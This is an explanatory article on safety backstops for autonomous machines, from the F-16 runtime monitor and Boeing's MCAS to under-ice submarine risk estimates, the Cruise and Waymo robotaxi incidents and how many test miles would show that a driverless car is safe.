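In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested another gradual method on a modified F-16. Their software blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The software is also intended for AI pilots, but a human flew these tests, and an AI might push against the limits in ways that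 a test pilot would not think of.

All these methods depend on the machine perceiving its surroundings correctly. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, the car will correctly calculate the stopping distance to the wrong object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception, combining a learned system with a simpler safety component.

The monitor also enforces only the limits it has been given. A car can avoid every collision and still run out of energy before it reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks that a command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

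### MCAS, which relied on the pilots to correct it

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that could override its pilots. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when pilots flew it by hand with the nose high. If a sensor showed too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An early version also required a high g-force to act. Boeing dropped the g-force requirement when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, and increased the tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

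On 29 October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft's automated MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failure on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX led to a crash that killed 157 people.

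Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots as the backup and assumed that they would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor, so its test pilots did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the failure would cause. A US House committee later reported that in 2012 one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were in a worse position than the test pilots because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

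Pilots did correct MCAS once. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand. When the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Auto GCAS must not activate when equipment it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt its manoeuvre. MCAS had no check on its sensor, and it could start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from moving the tail nose-down, but this did not stop MCAS. There was also no check on whether the pilots could recover the aircraft after a command from MCAS. The switching rule requires that check for an untrusted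 controller, and software added to make an aircraft safer can need it just as much.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the column. The comparison alone would have kept MCAS inactive on both fatal flights, when the sensors differed by about 21 and 59 degrees.

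## Submarines sent under ice at an agreed risk of loss

The engineers behind the F-16's collision avoidance system could calculate whether the aircraft would recover, but those who send robotic submarines under Antarctic ice shelves have no comparable way to show that a submarine will come back. After losing one in 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton began to estimate the chance of loss before a campaign and to compare it with a limit set by its director.

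Ice shelves are the floating edges of ice sheets, and scientists send submarines beneath them to find out how seawater melts the ice from below. One of them, Autosub3, was an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) 6.7 metres long that weighed 3.6 tonnes. It could travel about 400 kilometres at 1.7 metres per second.

### Out of reach under the ice

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a submerged submarine cannot receive radio commands or satellite navigation signals. Sound carries further, but *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports that Autosub3's acoustic link could send digital data only about 500 metres. Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues (2012) report that their ship lost all contact with the submarine once it was more than five kilometres under the ice.

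In open water, a submarine with a fault can rise to the surface and report its position. An ice shelf is typically 180 metres thick even at its seaward edge, so a submarine that rises beneath one is pressed against the ice. A remotely operated vehicle might retrieve it from a few hundred metres inside the edge. Further in, a crew could drill down to it with hot water, but this would be very expensive and they would need to know exactly where it was. Brito and colleagues put the chance of recovery at almost zero. The submarine therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, because the nearest safe state is back in open water.

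### The loss of Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, disappeared under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres inside the Fimbul Ice Shelf. It was on its second mission under an ice shelf. The only other AUV to have attempted such a mission had disappeared on its first.

Nobody could examine the wreck of Autosub2, so the board of inquiry estimated how likely each possible cause was. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, rates a loss of power and an abort command as equally likely. An abort is a fail-safe in open water because it brings the submarine to the surface for collection, but under an ice shelf it can strand a working submarine. A person with a live link to the submarine might have cancelled a mistaken abort but could not have restored the power.

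The board thought the original fault most probably arose during manufacture or assembly (52%) or maintenance (25%), and less probably in design (14%). It recommended particular care with electrical connectors and wiring. It criticised the design team for having no formal procedure for assessing risk, but accepted that the engineering was sound. Its main recommendations included developing a risk management strategy and analysing the submarine's reliability before any future campaign.

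### From old faults to a chance of loss

Submarines had made only three earlier missions under ice shelves, and two had ended in loss, so the engineers could not estimate the risk of loss just by counting how often submarines failed to return. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, proposed using Autosub3's record in open water instead. That record contained 63 faults from 28 missions, and ten more missions without a fault.

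They asked outside experts how likely each fault would be to cause the loss of the submarine if it happened under an ice shelf. The experts also answered for open water, coastal water and sea ice, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Brito and colleagues used these ratings as weights to combine the answers of eight experts:

p = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Each *p* on the right is one expert's probability and each *w* is that expert's confidence. In one incident, Autosub3 failed to home in on a signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the crew stopped it by acoustic command. By the weighted average, this fault had a 2% chance of causing loss in open water and a nearly 50% chance under an ice shelf.

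The next step was to build a survival curve, which shows the chance that the submarine is still safe after a given distance. The curve starts at 1. At each distance where a fault occurred, the engineers multiplied it by

1 − p/n

where *p* is the fault's chance of causing loss and *n* is the number of records that extend at least that far. If 20 records reach 50 kilometres, and a fault there has a 0.4 chance of causing loss, the curve drops by 2% of its height at that point.

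The curve based on the more optimistic experts fell by about 0.1 in the first 30 kilometres and by only 0.02 in the next 70. Many of the risky faults had shown up early, which suggested starting with a trial run in open water, where the ship could track the submarine, order it to the surface and recover it if anything went wrong.

Such a run helps only if the risk per kilometre falls with distance. Suppose that it stays constant at 0.0002 per kilometre. The chance of loss over 500 kilometres is then

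1 − e^(−0.0002 × 500) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

It would still be 9.5% after a successful trial run, because the next kilometre is always as dangerous as the last. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, give a smooth curve in which the risk does fall. The chance of surviving *d* kilometres is

S(d) = e^(−(d/3055)^0.57)

On this curve, the chance of loss over the first 100 kilometres is about 13%. If the submarine has already completed 48 kilometres in open water, the chance of losing it over the next 100 is 1 − S(148)/S(48), or about 8%.

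### Meeting the director's limit

The centre planned to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in January 2009. The director, as the submarine's responsible owner, had already set a limit on the risk of loss for each of four possible programmes. The procedure for setting such limits covered only financial factors: the cost of buying, running and replacing the submarine, how much it had already been used, and how much financial risk the owner was willing to take.

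| Programme | Director's limit | First estimates, optimistic to pessimistic | Trial run needed before each mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three missions under the ice shelf | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Six missions under the ice shelf | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The first estimates of the risk of loss were all above the director's limits. The engineers then excluded one mission's faults from the calculation because they had found the cause and redesigned the part responsible. They also allowed for the extra confidence that successful trial runs before the campaign would provide. With these runs included, the estimates fell to exactly the director's limits.

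A 48-kilometre trial run would have cut the risk of loss in the smallest programme to 3.5%, but Brito and colleagues considered this an unnecessary use of ship time and deliberately chose the distance that matched the 10% limit. The extra 20 kilometres would have taken Autosub3 a little over three hours per mission, or about ten hours of ship time in all, and reduced the risk by roughly two thirds. A stated limit makes this trade-off easy to see, but it also encourages planners to accept as much risk as it allows.

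The reduced estimates were also less reliable than their precision suggests, because they used only the optimistic experts. For ice shelves, these were two of the eight, Clayton Jones and Tom Curtin. The researchers had sorted the experts by how their answers were distributed. Oddly, this made Curtin an optimist and Barbara Fletcher a pessimist, even though his estimates of the chance of loss per fault averaged 20% and hers averaged 7%.

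The eight experts' averages ranged from 7% to 39%. For the homing fault alone, their answers ranged from 1% to 90%. Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. For a loose rudder that the crew found and fixed on deck, six experts put the risk below 1%, but two assumed that nobody had noticed it before the dive and gave much higher figures. Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations for experts to reconsider or complete their answers, but the first estimates were unchanged when Brito and Griffiths published them a year later.

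More experienced experts might not have solved the problem. Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that technical expertise does not make people better at giving unbiased probabilities. They call the risk of loss a "trans-scientific" question, one that can be stated in scientific terms but not answered by science alone. The method still improved on the earlier practice, in which Griffiths, who worked closely with the Autosub team, judged the faults alone. Anyone could now see whose opinions had produced the estimate and how much it depended on them.

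### Under Pine Island Glacier

The team found no sea ice in front of the glacier, which was unusual, so they started with the three shorter missions and planned to do the longer ones next. After a test in open water, Autosub3 went 30 kilometres under the ice and back three times. The ship left to work elsewhere and returned to the meeting point at the programmed time.

On its fourth mission, Autosub3 was following the underside of the ice, about 55 kilometres in, when it rose into a crevasse and hit the side, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*. Its collision avoidance had failed. The impact damaged its nose and some of its instruments, but the submarine ended the survey early and returned to open water on its own.

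The experts had not assessed a collision like this because every fault on their list came from open water, where there are no crevasses overhead. They could use the method to estimate how much worse a known fault would be under ice, but not to include a danger that existed only there. Three of the centre's own specialists now judged that such a collision had a 58% chance of causing loss.

The team could easily repair the damage. The submarine had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the chief scientist asked for two more missions to map it, each with about 100 kilometres under the ice. Brito and Griffiths added the collision to their model and estimated the risk of loss at about 5% per mission, or 9% for both.

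Those figures seem too low. The published curve gives them only if the 48 kilometres of the trial run count towards the 100 kilometres under the ice. If the submarine completes the trial run and then travels 100 kilometres under the ice, the curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% for both. That is still below the 20% limit, but the director had set that limit for all six missions, not just the last two.

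The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 completed them after another test in open water. *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team learned on 31 January that the submarine was back, when its range and bearing appeared on a laptop. It had spent 167 hours and travelled 510 kilometres under the glacier in six missions.

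Brito and Griffiths credit this success to years of improvements to the submarine and to how its team operated it. They may be right, but a single campaign is weak evidence for any particular estimate of the risk, because a submarine with a 50% risk of loss would still have had an even chance of returning.

Another British submarine, nicknamed Boaty McBoatface, later spent 51 hours under Antarctic ice, including 20 hours beneath a section of ice shelf 550 metres thick, Marine Technology News reported. Collecting expert judgments is slow, so Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, looked for a way to apply existing judgments to new cases.

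### The disappearance of Ran

The University of Gothenburg in Sweden began using its submarine Ran in 2018. In 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica and made the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

Ran returned to the region in January 2024. The ice there was 200 to 500 metres thick, and the ship had no continuous contact with the submarine during dives. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme Ran was working for, the team programmed each route in advance and built up the missions in stages. They began near the seabed and outside the ice, and used what they learned to plan surveys closer to the underside of the ice.

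Ran completed several dives but did not reach the meeting point after the last one planned for the expedition. *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* (2024) describes how the ship broke off its journey home and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. They found nothing, and the expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, believed that Ran was still deep under the Dotson Ice Shelf.

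Ran was lost despite two years of experience with the same ice shelf and a careful approach. Without the wreck or a signal, nobody can tell whether the submarine hit something, lost its way or broke down. The University of Gothenburg expects to receive a replacement, Ran II, in the winter of 2026/2027. According to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, Ran II will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. These improvements could help prevent a similar loss if Ran got lost or responded badly to a fault, but they would help little if it suddenly lost power.

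Wåhlin said the team had known Ran could be lost, and called it "a better end than it gathering dust in a garage". The insurance covered only Ran's remaining value, so the university needed a large donation to cover the rest of the price of a new submarine. Swedish researchers went almost three years without a vehicle of this kind.

### When the risk falls on other people

Accepting a stated chance of loss makes sense for these submarines because the owner makes the decision, pays most of the cost and shares in the benefit. The worst likely result is the loss of an expensive but replaceable machine and its latest data, and a submarine that never goes under the ice collects no data there. The owner may even choose to believe the optimistic experts, since the owner will pay if they are wrong.

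The same reasoning fails when a machine can hurt people who have not agreed to the risk. They may gain nothing from the mission, and insurance cannot replace a person as it can a machine. The machine's price is no guide to how much risk they should have to accept, so somebody other than the owner has to set the limit. US launch rules, for example, cap the expected number of public casualties at 0.0001 per launch. A submarine with a 10% chance of loss would meet that standard if such losses caused, on average, no more than one casualty per 1,000. This is easy to believe under an ice shelf, because nobody is there.

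Brito and colleagues list divers, small boats and commercial ships among the hazards of coastal water, but they asked the experts only about the loss of the submarine. Their model would count a mission as a success if the submarine injured a diver and returned undamaged. To protect divers near a coast, engineers would have to estimate the chance of injury separately. Expert opinions that differ more than fivefold would be poor evidence that this chance was as low as one in 10,000.

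## Driverless cars that must stop safely on their own

A driverless car operates among people who never agreed to the risk it brings. It can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but stopping can also do harm. In October 2023, a car belonging to the American company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. In December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stalled across the city during a power cut and blocked emergency crews.

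### The car asks and a person answers

Radio delay is a smaller problem on the road than the time a remote worker takes to respond. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo put the delay between its cars and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about six metres in 250 milliseconds, but it goes much further while the person responds, even if they are already watching.

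Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). They answer the cars' questions but do not steer or brake. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a team based in the United States can move a stopped car, by sending a prompt that makes it move at about 3 km/h. Tesla told a senator that its staff can drive a car directly at up to 16 km/h as a last resort. A short delay in the remote connection matters much less at such speeds.

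Besides being able to wait, the car must recognise when it needs help and reject bad advice. Seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

### Driving on, pulling over or stopping in the lane

A robotaxi's operational design domain can limit the roads it uses, its speed and the weather it drives in. The car can check some of these limits against a map. Waymo's cars, for example, could carry passengers on freeways in five metropolitan areas until November 2026. Other limits depend on what the sensors detect, since a stored map will not show a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

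A driverless car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates the requirement. The industry standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option.

Cruise's cars responded differently depending on how much of their driving ability remained. A filing by Cruise (2024) describes this scheme and includes two investigations of the San Francisco crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

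| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| Fault in a safety system, but still able to drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
| Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main self-driving system | Slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
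| Total loss of the main system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Stopping in the lane is easiest for a damaged car, but other vehicles may run into it or get stuck behind it. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must detect what is around and underneath it while it moves.

Cruise had separate rules for collisions. The car was to make an emergency stop and stay put after a severe collision, but pull over into the outermost lane after a milder one. The software therefore had to determine the severity within moments, when a person the car had hit might be too close for its sensors to detect.

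### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
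|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
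| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about six metres beyond its first stop |

Exponent traced the pull-over to two errors. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg. The software also located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision, which placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact, which triggered the milder response of pulling over.

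The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have left it where it was. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. By the time of the impact, it no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

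The car stopped dragging her because of a check designed for other problems. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software classified the car as no longer fit to drive. Without that check, the car might have kept moving for up to 30 metres while it looked for a place to stop.

The remote staff connected quickly, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. One staff member had seen the woman thrown onto the hood, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. If the software had kept the car still until a person answered, the staff could have told it to stay there. Koopman argues that a short wait is worth the disruption to traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to pull over quickly because of criticism that its cars blocked the streets. Two months before the crash, the City and County of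 San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had warned state regulators that interference from driverless cars would undermine already stretched emergency services.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said the corrected version would have kept the car stationary after this collision.

### What regulators were not told

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after its first stop. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. In those briefings, employees played a video, or tried to over poor internet connections, but did not mention the dragging. The company also left it out of its first two written reports to the National Highway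 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. But Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and that California's utilities commission fined it $112,500.

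These penalties matter for safety as well as honesty. Regulators cannot watch a driverless car closely enough to correct it, so they have to control it through permits and recalls. To use those powers well, they need to know what the car did, and the company holds most of the evidence.

### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

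Waymo told California's utilities commission that the cars coped with the first outages, which began around noon. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers came late. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped before intersections and others in the middle of them. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the backlog of requests added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was new and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet.

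A company that plans its staffing as if cars will need help independently will have too few people when a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, this keeps 25 people busy, well below the 70 Waymo had on duty in February 2026. If a blackout then causes 500 cars in one city to send a request every two minutes, those cars alone need 125 people.

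City officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some reports described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so many cars probably stopped more than once.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo blames the backlog, but a car without a connection could not have received an answer however many staff were available.

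### How stopped cars block a city

Other drivers can usually go around one stalled car, and a tow truck can reach it, but two stalled side by side can close a street. The queue behind them can block the next intersection and keep the tow truck away. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, someone may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

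The danger to an emergency vehicle also grows with the number of blockages. If stalled cars blocked one intersection in 1,000 at random, an ambulance crossing 20 intersections would have about a 2% chance of meeting a blockage. If they blocked one in 20, the chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services that day, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city has said its records are incomplete, so there may have been other cases.

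Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car, but they first have to reach the company by phone. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency workers moved.

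Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking at the kerb was a much better safe state than waiting at an intersection. The software had treated the wait as a brief pause, although it could last for minutes. A time limit on the wait might have helped by making the car either take its turn at the intersection or find somewhere to park.

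The company has since given its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and introduced a way to prioritize problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired.

The software update should lead to fewer questions from the cars in the next blackout, but another kind of disaster could prompt different ones. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut communications at the same time, so the cars would need to get out of traffic without contacting anyone.

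### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began to carry passengers on freeways in November 2025. A collision there is likely to be more severe, because a car at 105 km/h has nearly seven times the energy it has at 40 km/h. Road works and police activity soon caused trouble. Before the launch, the company's engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, had said that both can be different on freeways, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

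In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones near Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the software on all 3,871 of its vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For instance, it might have chosen an empty closed lane over a crowded open one.

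Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone in May despite signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). It eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while crews cleared debris. Several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

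The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states as well. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

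That description is hard to accept for the construction zones. Human drivers also misread road works, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a closure that confuses one car may well confuse the next. The shared software also lets the company correct the whole fleet at once, though the June update evidently did not solve the problem.

Remote assistance is a poor safeguard against this kind of error, because software that has not recognised a construction zone will not request help with it. Stopping is also more dangerous on a freeway, where the traffic behind is moving fast, so the car needs to recognise the closure early enough to stay in an open lane.

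### What the rules require now

A California law, AB 1777, has applied in full since July 2026 and requires companies to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute wait, but firefighters have found that even when they get through, the remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

The DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that let it restrict part of a company's service to protect the public, and let police cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Under the freeway ban, Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service in 2023. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to devise its own fallback and submit evidence to the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

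Federal rules are less detailed about the people who give remote advice. Markey's inquiry found that companies set their own limits on communication delay. He plans a bill covering that delay, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting. A limit on delay would help where staff move cars directly. It would have made little difference in San Francisco, where the Cruise car did not wait for advice and the Waymo cars waited minutes for a free assistant. Those failures would be addressed more directly by rules on how quickly a company must answer during a surge and what the car does until then.

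### Would a driver on board have done better?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably also have hit the woman in the Cruise collision. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and at least 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Because the difference is only 0.2 seconds, a quick driver might have hit her at a much lower speed. A cautious driver who saw her stranded in the next lane might have slowed down before the Nissan struck her. The Cruise car had accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing directly in front of it. Once she had landed in its lane, its software could still have avoided her by braking immediately, faster than any human could react.

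A driver would almost certainly have prevented the dragging. Exponent accepts that an alert person would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Even someone who was only supervising could have helped. In the virtual-reality experiment on takeovers, people needed 2.63 seconds on average to respond. A supervisor who took that long after the impact would have braked about 0.8 seconds after the car began to move again, and six seconds before it finally came to rest. (The Nissan's driver, who was human, hit the woman without braking and fled.)

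In the blackout, human drivers would still have been stuck in heavy traffic, but they would not have needed permission to cross a dark intersection, follow a police officer's signals or back up to let an ambulance through. On the freeway, most drivers would have understood the cones and patrol cars, and one who missed them could have corrected the mistake without waiting for a software update.

Stalled robotaxis do not by themselves justify putting a driver in every car, because doing so could prevent stalls and still lead to more injuries. Someone supervising a car that rarely needs help will find it hard to stay alert, and someone driving it will make ordinary human mistakes. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

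## How much testing would show that a driverless car is safe

Waymo can compare its safety record with that of human drivers because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new driverless car has no such record. The car could instead be tested on real roads, usually with a trained person ready to take over, but fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a dangerous car could complete a very long test without one.

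### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a car with a rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of covering *n* miles without a death. If a car does cover them, engineers can say with 95% confidence that

r ≤ 3/n

On American roads in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are no worse, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016) published this figure in *Driving to Safety* and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. At the time, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years.

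The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### Why a comparison takes billions of miles

A company that wants to show its cars are safer than human drivers has to compare two rates. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and a car that is 20% safer would cause about nine. Chance alone typically moves such counts by about three, so it can easily hide the difference. With more miles the gap between the counts grows faster than the chance variation, but slowly. The distance needed is

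n = c × (2.49 / (h − c))²

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *c* is the car's. The number 2.49 allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the car safer, and gives an 80% chance of recognising a car that really is. For a car that is 20% safer, the formula gives 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars more than 500 years. For one that is 5% safer, it gives 215 billion.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show that its cars injure fewer people long before it can show that they kill fewer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that, with 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. A lower injury rate makes a lower death rate more likely but does not guarantee it, since a car might avoid most minor collisions and still have an occasional deadly one.

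### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among five versions of its software. If results from earlier versions don't apply to the newest, it has only 55 million miles of evidence, and its death rate could be as high as five times the human rate.

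Discarding all the earlier evidence after an update would often be too strict, because the update may leave most of the software unchanged. Bayesian statistics can combine what engineers already had reason to believe with what they have seen since, but the result depends on how confident they were at the start. Suppose that a car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate, and that it then drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who was 90% confident in the lower rate would become about 99% confident, while a regulator who gave it only a 10% chance would now give it about 47%.

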